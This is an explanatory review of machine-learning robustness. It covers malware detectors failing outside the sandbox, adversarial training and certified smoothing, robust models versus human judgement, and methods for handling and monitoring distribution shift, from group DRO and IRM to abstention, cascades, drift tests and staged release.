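Malware can defeat a detector without anyone calculating a perturbation. Researchers often train detectors on recordings of what programs do in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it is safe to run them. *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings* (Kaya, 2023), a University of Maryland thesis, tested such detectors on about a million recordings from a security company's customers in 2018. The malicious programs in these recordings had got past the company's defences and infected real computers.

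One detector caught 92.4% of malware in recordings from the sandbox it was trained on, but only 3.8% on customers' computers. In both cases it was set to flag 1% of harmless programs. When Kaya chose its settings using recordings from real computers, it caught 13.6% of the malware there.

Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended this work in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. The table gives approximate detection rates, again at a 1% false alarm rate.

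| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | 49% |

Better training methods raised the last two figures only to 22% and 52%. The lower detection rate also makes each alarm less reliable. If 5% of programs are malicious, 83% of alarms are correct when the detection rate is 95%, as in the sandbox, but only 47% are correct when it is 17%.

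Part of the drop comes from which programs reach the detector. Security products first filter out the easy cases with simpler checks, so the detector receives mostly difficult ones. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of programs to reflect this, detection fell from 95% to about 60%, even on sandbox recordings.

The detectors had also learned shortcuts. One sandbox probably had a Chinese web browser preinstalled. In its test recordings, 6.5% of programs interacted with the browser, and all of them were malicious. On customers' computers, only 0.2% of programs did so, and none was malicious. Some malware also stays inactive in a sandbox to avoid analysis, so a detector learns to treat very short recordings as suspicious, even though they are not a sign of malware on real computers.

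These results therefore combine deliberate evasion with an accidental distribution shift. Malware authors try to escape detection, but they did not choose the sandbox's browser. The results also come from one company's data, collected over about six months in 2018, so current products may do better or worse.

Running every suspicious program in a sandbox first would avoid the mismatch, but it would take time, and in Kaya's data, more than 60% of an average malicious program's infections happened within 48 hours of its first appearance.

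### Are calculated attacks rare or just unreported?

Later work has not found a clear case of a real attacker using gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. A recurring problem is that academics carried out the attacks without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' conclusion for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't see such a system's gradients or send it test queries.

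The main reply is that incidents are rarely disclosed. A company has little reason to announce that someone fooled its model, and public databases can include only disclosed incidents. Even researchers who report weaknesses may withhold names, as those in both studies of commercial cars did. A successful attack may also go unnoticed, and an altered file doesn't necessarily show how the attacker found the alteration.

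The phishing data have a related gap because they cover only pages about which the model was uncertain. An adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong, so the most successful attacks might never have reached the people who examined those pages. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

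Secrecy could explain the lack of documented cases, but that possibility isn't evidence of hidden attacks. Old tricks still get past deployed detectors, so calculated attacks are probably rare where those tricks work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that a real attacker might use random trial and error instead of gradients.

This could change if simple methods stop working or calculated ones become easier to use. Some attacks already need little computing time. Ma and colleagues' method, for example, produces a fake sign in 27 minutes. The expertise needed is probably a larger obstacle, but ready-made software could reduce it.

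## Can training make a model resist small perturbations, and at what cost?

Training can make an image classifier much harder to fool, but no known method makes it fully resistant, and the methods that work lower its accuracy on unaltered images. The most successful method is adversarial training, in which the developer alters images to fool the model throughout training and trains it on them. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to each input, protects against smaller changes but provides a mathematical guarantee.

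### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here L is the loss and f is the model with weights θ. The inner maximum finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights in response. Mądry and colleagues based their training method on this min-max problem and trace similar formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

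An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can lower a linear model's score by up to ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values, so adversarial training favours models with a small sum. Suppose a positive score means the image is classified correctly. Model A uses 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and typically scores 0.5. Model B uses only 100 of those pixels, with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and typically scores 0.3. Ordinary training favours A because it scores higher. But if ε is 0.01, an attacker can lower A's score by 1.0, to −0.5, and B's by only 0.05, to 0.25, so only A misclassifies the image.

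Adversarial training therefore favours B, which ignores 9,900 pixels that carried weak but real information. Losing that information is one reason to expect lower accuracy on unaltered images.

### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD, an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. The software takes a batch of one or two thousand images and gives each a random starting perturbation. With the weights fixed, it takes ten attack steps of 2 grey levels each, keeping every pixel within 8 grey levels of its original value. It then updates the weights once to lower the loss. Because the weights have changed, the next batch needs new attacks.

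A rough count shows why this takes so much computation. Running the network forwards takes about one unit of work, passing the gradient back through the layers takes another, and calculating the changes to the weights takes a third, so an ordinary training step takes 3 units per image. Attack steps skip the weight calculation, so ten of them take 20 units. Bartoldson and colleagues use a loss that balances accuracy on the original and attacked versions of each image, so their weight update takes 6. The total is 26 units, nearly nine times the work of an ordinary step, which is consistent with their own figure of nine times.

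Using one attack step and a simpler loss would reduce the total to about 5 units, but training this way can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a network on one-step attacks. With a budget of 4 grey levels, the network had 87.9% clean accuracy and 61.6% robust accuracy. With a budget of 8, clean accuracy was still 84.9%, but robust accuracy was zero. The network had probably learned to make the one-step attack fail, which is much easier than becoming robust. A modified one-step method avoided this collapse and reached 42.4% robust accuracy.

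When one-step training works, it can come close to multi-step training. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a one-step method gave a small network 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, while ten-step training gave 23.8%. But at the largest budget, the one-step method fell to zero, while ten-step training still reached 4.1%.

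### From 44% to 75%

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with attacks allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels, an ordinary network had 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' model had 87.1% and 44.0%. By late 2020, the best robust accuracy was 65.9%, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74%.

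Much of the recent progress came from scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial ones made by image generators. This took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Better artificial images change B and E. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the study's best model used. An extrapolation that long is very uncertain, but it suggests that scaling up current methods won't solve the problem.

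Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, because some attacks change the correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fitted their original label. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one image labeled "horse". Attacks on ordinary networks look like faint noise, but fooling a robust network may require changing what the picture seems to show. These images shouldn't count as errors. If the estimate is right, they account for about 10 of the 26 points that the best model lost, though the human study was small.

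### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how well an ordinary model would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The last column of the table gives the difference in percentage points between each robust model and an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, averaged over the models. The other figures are percentages, except for the number of models.

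| Test and budget | Models | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, clean | Average gap, matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 98 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 size 0.5 | 20 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 grey levels | 38 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | 30 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | −8.5 |

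On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust model in the first row makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%). The two models have different designs, so this comparison overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. The matched comparison is fairer, but for about half the models Bunzel had to use a related architecture instead of the same one. When he kept only exact matches, the accuracy gap was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

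The averages also include weak early models. Ordinary networks in the same general family as the CIFAR-10 record holder score about 95–96%, so the best current robust model may lose only about two percentage points of accuracy. That could be an underestimate, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models trained on extra data, which might have helped an ordinary network too.

The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a better result on these tests since.

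Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and assume that the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. The robust CIFAR-10 model then makes fewer errors overall when

75.3·q > (99.5 − 93.6)·(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 7%. If an error under attack is ten times as costly as any other, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. Even that is a lot of calculated attacks, given that researchers have found no documented case of a real attacker using gradients. A company with a few very damaging errors to fear could still reasonably choose the robust model.

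### A guarantee from random noise

RobustBench's figures show only that particular attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain ℓ2 size, whatever attack produces it.

Their method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this top answer for a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no perturbation smaller than the following radius can change g's answer:

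radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. More noise or greater agreement between the copies gives a larger radius.

The proof starts from the fact that perturbing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Some copies may cross into a region where f gives another answer. Cohen and colleagues show that, for a given p, the most copies cross when the boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. Even then, the share that keeps the top answer is

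Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.2 lowers this share from 90% to 68%, so g's answer stays the same. The share falls to 50% at a size of 0.32, which is the radius.

Ford and colleagues use the same relation to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but their estimate can fail when the boundary curves. For a smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds whatever the boundary's shape.

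The guarantee can hold even when the answer is wrong, so Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of images that g classifies correctly and with a large enough radius. The table shows their ImageNet results in percent.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
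| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

Stronger noise allows larger radii but also hides the object, so accuracy falls. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76% on the same kind of photographs.

These radii are small for a perturbation spread over the whole image. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each. The ImageNet budget in Bunzel's table allows all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image to change by 4 grey levels each. That perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, twice the largest radius Cohen and colleagues list.

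Smoothing also makes the model slower to use. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software has to estimate a lower limit from samples. If f gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies of an image, p could still be as low as 0.9931 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. With 100,000 identical answers, the radius rises only to 0.95. Certifying one image can therefore take thousands of runs of the network, which might be acceptable for a medical scan but not for a car's camera.

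### Larger models and longer reasoning

Models may become more robust simply by having more parameters. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points less often with ten times as many parameters. But larger models tend to have more training data, and when the researchers fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points while the effect of size fell only slightly, to 12.5.

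The attacks in this comparison were visible changes, such as coloured shapes laid over the picture, artificial blur and drawings of the objects. None of them used gradients, so the trend doesn't show that larger models resist small calculated perturbations.

Some models can also spend more computing time on each answer by reasoning in words first. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues found longer reasoning protected OpenAI's models against many text attacks but did little against image attacks. Image attacks fooled one of these models 46% of the time, and the rate fell only to 39% at the longest reasoning tested.

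McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked image, and that adversarial training makes this more likely. They tested three related vision-language models on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with step-by-step reasoning.

| Adversarial training | Original photographs | Attacked photographs |
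|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| Light | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Extensive | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on attacked photographs by 6.5 points for the ordinary model and by 9.5 and 11 points for the two robust models. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But they didn't test whether those gains were larger than the first, and with 200 photographs the difference could easily be chance. Adversarial training itself had a much clearer effect, but both robust models did about 10 points worse than the ordinary one on the original photographs when all three reasoned.

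A second experiment gives stronger support. The attacker had full access to each model and tried to make it give the wrong colour, shape or texture for an object. McDonald and colleagues added text telling the model to trust a written description over the image, and repeated the description to increase computation. With five repetitions, the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the model rose from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for the ordinary one. The perturbation budget was very large, at 64 grey levels. Still, 63 steps take little time, so the method slows an attack but doesn't prevent it.

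### Do robust models see what people see?

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that resist tiny perturbations recognise objects as people do. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet models, two at a time, and searched the output of an image generator for pictures that the two models confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. For each of the 1,008 pictures they made, ten people from a group of 60 chose between the two classes.

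Each model agreed with people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made to target it, which is no better than chance. About 86% of the time, a person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the picture. The models did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way.

The two models always give opposite answers and a person has to side with one of them, so the average has to be 50%. The researchers could have found that people consistently sided with one model, but did not. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's probabilities, that model matched them 86% to 88% of the time.

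Pictures made to target other models avoid this problem. The four models agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on these pictures. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. Those models agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust models among the 17 did not agree with people noticeably more often.

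All 21 models were robust, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training moves models closer to or further from human judgement. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with small images in which people tended to agree with a robust model rather than an ordinary one. The two results are compatible because adversarial training controls how a model responds to images very close to its training photographs, and these strange generated pictures are far from those.

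### Does resistance to attack help when conditions change?

New conditions also take a model outside that range, so there is no general reason to expect adversarial training to help with them. It could even make a model rely more on shortcuts. Suppose a model has to tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds in the training photographs are on water. The bird's shape contributes a signal of size 1 and the background a signal of size 3. An attacker who can reduce each by 0.9 leaves 0.1 of the first and 2.1 of the second, so the background goes from three times as strong as the shape to 21 times as strong. A model trained on such images will rely more on the background, and will then misclassify a duck in a field.

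Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget increased reliance on misleading cues. Training with an ℓ∞ budget did the same when the misleading cue had the larger scale. This description of their results follows the summary by Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*.

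If the shape instead had a signal of 3 and the background 1, the same attack would nearly erase the background and push the model towards the shape. Wang and colleagues analysed a linear model with one reliable cue and one misleading cue, then measured accuracy on data where the misleading cue no longer predicted the label. If that cue had been only moderately reliable in the training data, training with ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy over a wide range of conditions. If it had been almost always right, training with ℓ∞ perturbations helped only when the reliable cue was easier to learn. When the misleading cue was easier, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could lower accuracy.

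Their experiments used artificial data with just two features. They say it is hard to measure how easily a model can learn each cue in real data, so a developer can't yet use the theory to predict which outcome to expect from a real model.

The evidence from real images is also mixed. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network handled random noise better than an ordinary network did, but handled a severe contrast change much worse. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* trained networks on photographs covered with coloured geometric patterns. The networks then handled new shapes and rotations of the patterns, but not new colours. In both cases, training helped with changes similar to those the model was trained on.

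The loss of clean accuracy may matter more in new conditions than on the original test. On the hypothetical line from the discussion of accuracy under shift, with a at −0.3 and b at 0.8, a model with 99.5% clean accuracy would score about 96% on the new data and one with 93.6% would score about 82%, so a gap of 6 points would grow to 14. Robust models may not follow the same line as ordinary ones, and on noisy images they probably do better than it predicts.

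## Can a system be prepared for a change in its data, or detect one?

Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to single inputs. A developer who expects the whole population of inputs to change, for example because a camera will be used more at night, needs other methods, each of which assumes something about how the new data will differ from the old. If that assumption is wrong, someone has to notice the problem, and the model's confidence is a poor guide because the change in the data often distorts it.

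### Importance weighting

Suppose a camera system's data are 90% day and 10% night, and the model gets 2% of day photographs and 20% of night photographs wrong. The measured error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If half the photographs in use are taken at night, the error rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, although the model is the same. Importance weighting recovers this figure from the old data by multiplying each example's error by

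weight = share in use / share in the old data

The weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for day and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for night, so the weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%. A developer can also use the weights in training, so the model learns as if half the data came from the night.

The method assumes that the developer knows the new mix and that the error within each condition stays the same. It also needs examples of every condition. With no night photographs, the night weight would be 0.5 / 0, which is undefined. If a condition has only a few examples, the estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 test photographs, weighting raises the 95% margin of error from about 1.2 percentage points to about 4, because most of the weighted error comes from only 100 night photographs.

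Weighting is less effective in training large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights had a clear effect early in training, but that it then faded. For most of the ratios they tried, up to 256 to 1, a network trained for long enough ended up indistinguishable from an unweighted one. A likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves almost no loss for the weights to multiply. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, but its size then depended on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights.

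### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) doesn't require a forecast of the new mix. It looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest loss on whichever group the model handles worst:

min over θ of max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

A model's error on any mix of groups is a weighted average of its errors on each group, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If a model gets 5% wrong by day and 8% wrong by night, its error on any mix of the two is at most 8%. The developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, and the guarantee doesn't cover a group that was absent from training.

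Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three tasks with a misleading cue. The first was telling water birds from land birds after the birds had been pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. The second was recognising blond hair in face photographs, where blond men were rare. The third was judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" appeared disproportionately often in contradictions. The table gives accuracy in percent. Upweighting is importance weighting that makes all groups count equally.

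| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| Hair colour | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Like weighting, group DRO fails when a network fits its training data perfectly, because no group has any training loss left to reduce. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on the worst hair-colour group, but only 41.1% test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues got the large gains only by stopping training early or penalising large parameters much more strongly than usual.

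### Invariant risk minimisation

A developer may have data from several places without knowing which cue is misleading. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of cows, which people usually photograph on grass. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show grass and 90% of those from another do, the link between grass and cows varies, while a cow's shape is equally informative in both countries. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. The practical version minimises

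sum over environments of [loss + λ·(slope of the loss when the model's output is scaled)²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that relies on grass will be overconfident in one country and underconfident in the other. Scaling its output down would lower the loss in the first, and scaling it up would lower the loss in the second, so the slopes aren't zero and the penalty is positive.

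Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that used only the shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 17.1% in the test, and one trained with IRM scored 66.9%. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.0%.

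In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, in their linear model, IRM is certain to ignore the misleading features only if there are more training environments than such features. A photograph could easily contain hundreds of misleading features, and few developers have data from hundreds of environments, such as different hospitals. For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that meets IRM's criterion almost perfectly in training but acts like an ordinary model in sufficiently different environments. If the misleading cues reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that training will find this predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports clear failures of the practical version of IRM on coloured digits when colour was the stable cue and shape was the misleading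 one.

### DomainBed and later benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four developers, then compared IRM with similar methods under equal conditions. They built DomainBed, which compares nine training methods on seven image collections, each containing several domains, such as photographs and sketches, or different camera-trap locations. They hid one domain at a time for testing and tried 20 random settings of each method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

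Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, which matches the statistics of features across domains, reached 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did better than in earlier papers because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully. They don't rule out that another method could beat ordinary training if given the same care.

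The way a developer chooses the settings can matter more than the method. On the coloured digits, IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% across the choices of hidden domain when the settings were chosen using data from the training domains. When they were chosen using labelled data from the hidden domain, IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on data that a developer preparing for an unknown change wouldn't have.

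Group DRO's poor result on DomainBed is consistent with its success with the birds. The bird test changed the balance between known groups, which the method is designed to handle, whereas DomainBed uses a test domain that was absent from training.

More recent evidence is mixed. The method introduced in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) scored 53.7% on camera-trap photographs from new locations, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training and 52.9% for the best earlier method tested. The new method is therefore not the only one that beat ordinary training, though its own developers reported these results. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), using information about each picture's style usually helped, but the gains were marginal for the largest pretrained models. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, a September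 2026 benchmark on recognising people's activities from phone sensors, no special training objective was significantly better than ordinary training overall, and several were significantly worse in one of the two settings. Well-tuned ordinary training is still a sensible first choice, and a special method is worth adopting only if it does better on data from several places.

### Adapting during use

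A model can also keep learning from the unlabelled inputs it receives. *Tent* (2020) adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

entropy = −Σ p·log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Lowering entropy therefore strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. This helps if the model is usually right about the new inputs, but the entropy is the same when the 0.9 is on the wrong class. A model that gives every input the same answer with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

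Models sometimes collapse in this way. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that adaptation can fail, or make a model worse, when the inputs mix several kinds of change, arrive in small batches or contain uneven numbers of each class. All three are common in practice. Part of the problem is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the current batch. These averages are poor when the batch is small or unbalanced. Adaptation can also fail in models without batch normalisation. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) found that Tent did worse than no adaptation on transformers, which don't use batch normalisation.

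*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) proposes a safeguard in which the system periodically reclassifies a bank of stored items and resets the model if too many fall into a single class. This would catch a collapse, but could miss a model that gets steadily worse while still using every class. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes how errors accumulate when a model trains on its own wrong predictions, and argues for occasionally asking a person for a label.

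### Abstaining when confidence is low

A developer can leave the model unchanged and withhold its answers when its confidence is below a threshold. The share of inputs that still get an answer is called coverage. A model with 80% accuracy could ideally answer 80% of inputs without a mistake, if the withheld answers were exactly the wrong ones. At 90% coverage, the best possible accuracy on the answered inputs is 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%.

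Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real models fall short of this ideal. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the gap grew as artificial corruption became more severe, so abstention became less useful as the models made more mistakes. They describe the models as "over-confidently wrong", and they saw the same problem on Camelyon17's tissue images from a new hospital.

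Correcting the confidence figures barely helps a model decline its wrong answers first. Temperature scaling, the usual method, divides all the raw class scores by one number, which makes the stated probabilities more accurate but hardly changes how answers rank by confidence. If a wrong answer has 95% confidence and a right one 90%, the model still declines the right one first after scaling lowers them to 80% and 75%. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap more because it changes the ranking, but Rabanser and Papernot made that comparison on unshifted data.

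Other studies find the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for Earth-observation images and found that, when the data shifted, their confidence could not be used to tell errors from correct outputs or to detect the shift. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Gemini's confidence changed only modestly when the model received a third as many video frames.

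*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) proposes a different signal, based on how much the model's learned probabilities could change without changing its answer. Answers that withstood larger changes tended to be correct more often. So far the method covers only a few fairly simple kinds of model.

### Handing over to a larger model

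A cascade sends an input to a larger model when a smaller model's confidence is too low. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) built a cascade that used the small model's prediction if its confidence was at least 70%. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the cascade was 92.2% accurate, compared with 94.1% for the large model alone, and used about 60% as much energy.

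Under mild noise, the small model kept many images it should have passed to the large model, which was still 84% accurate, compared with 67% for the small one. On a scale where 1 is ideal routing and 0 is random, routing quality fell from 0.69 to 0.35 under noise. Mitra and colleagues estimate that the cascade lost about 19 percentage points of recoverable accuracy as a result. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both models' accuracy to below 10%, so even perfect routing would have helped little.

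When the images deteriorated gradually over 30 frames, the share that the small model passed on fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, and accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. Predictions also flipped less often from frame to frame, so someone who monitored only the flip rate would have thought the system had become more reliable.

### Drift tests and false alarms

A drift test compares recent inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If a hospital tests 50 unrelated measurements every day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

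1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

every day. Dividing the 5% by 50 lowers the daily chance to about 5%, which still means about 18 days with false alarms a year. It also makes real changes harder to detect.

Most simple tests also assume that examples are independent. Suppose a reserve tests the average brightness of 10,000 photographs, 50 from each camera, and photographs from the same camera have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the average is then about five times what the test assumes, and a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 70%.

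A statistical test can correctly detect a shift that is too small to matter. With a million examples in each sample, a test will almost certainly detect a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation, which is unlikely to affect most models. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) note in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that there is still no settled best practice for detecting shift in images and other inputs with thousands of values.

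### Monitoring without labels

A developer can also monitor the model's outputs. Take the screening model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 18% of people when 10% are ill and 10.8% when 1% are ill. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the developer can work backwards from the share flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged − 0.1) / 0.8

A flag rate of 10.8% gives a prevalence of 1%.

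But the flag rate would also be 10.8% if 10% of people were still ill and sensitivity had fallen to 18%, because 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.108. The flag rate therefore can't show whether fewer people are ill or the model is missing 82% of those who are. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels also depend on assumptions about what has changed.

Monitoring works better when it looks for a known fault in the inputs, such as missing laboratory results in a hospital or glare on a camera. But a detector for such faults can also fail, as Tesla's did.

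### Local testing and staged release

The simplest way to prepare is often to collect data from the new setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a small set of them. A developer can train on some of these examples and keep the rest for testing.

A local test before use catches problems that are already present and fairly common, such as a different camera, a different mix of patients or a badly chosen threshold. It can miss failures in small groups. If 40 of 400 local photographs were taken at night and the model gets 20% of those wrong, the margin of error on that 20% is about 12 percentage points. The test also can't reveal a change that happens later, such as a pandemic or the first snow.

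Running the model on live data without showing anyone its output also exposes late and missing inputs that may not appear in a cleaned historical dataset. It can't show how staff will respond to the alerts.

In a staged release, a few sites or users get the system first, and the developer expands only if the results are good. This shows how people use the system and limits the harm if it fails. But early stages are unlikely to catch rare failures. If one use in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a first stage of 1,000 independent uses has about a 10% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 uses. Someone also has to recognise the failure, so each stage must last long enough for the outcomes to become known.

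The stages also need to cover different conditions. A million uses in one dry city show little about how the system will perform in a flood, and a summer trial shows little about winter. Retraining the model means starting the tests again, because the new version may behave differently in the field even if its laboratory score is the same.
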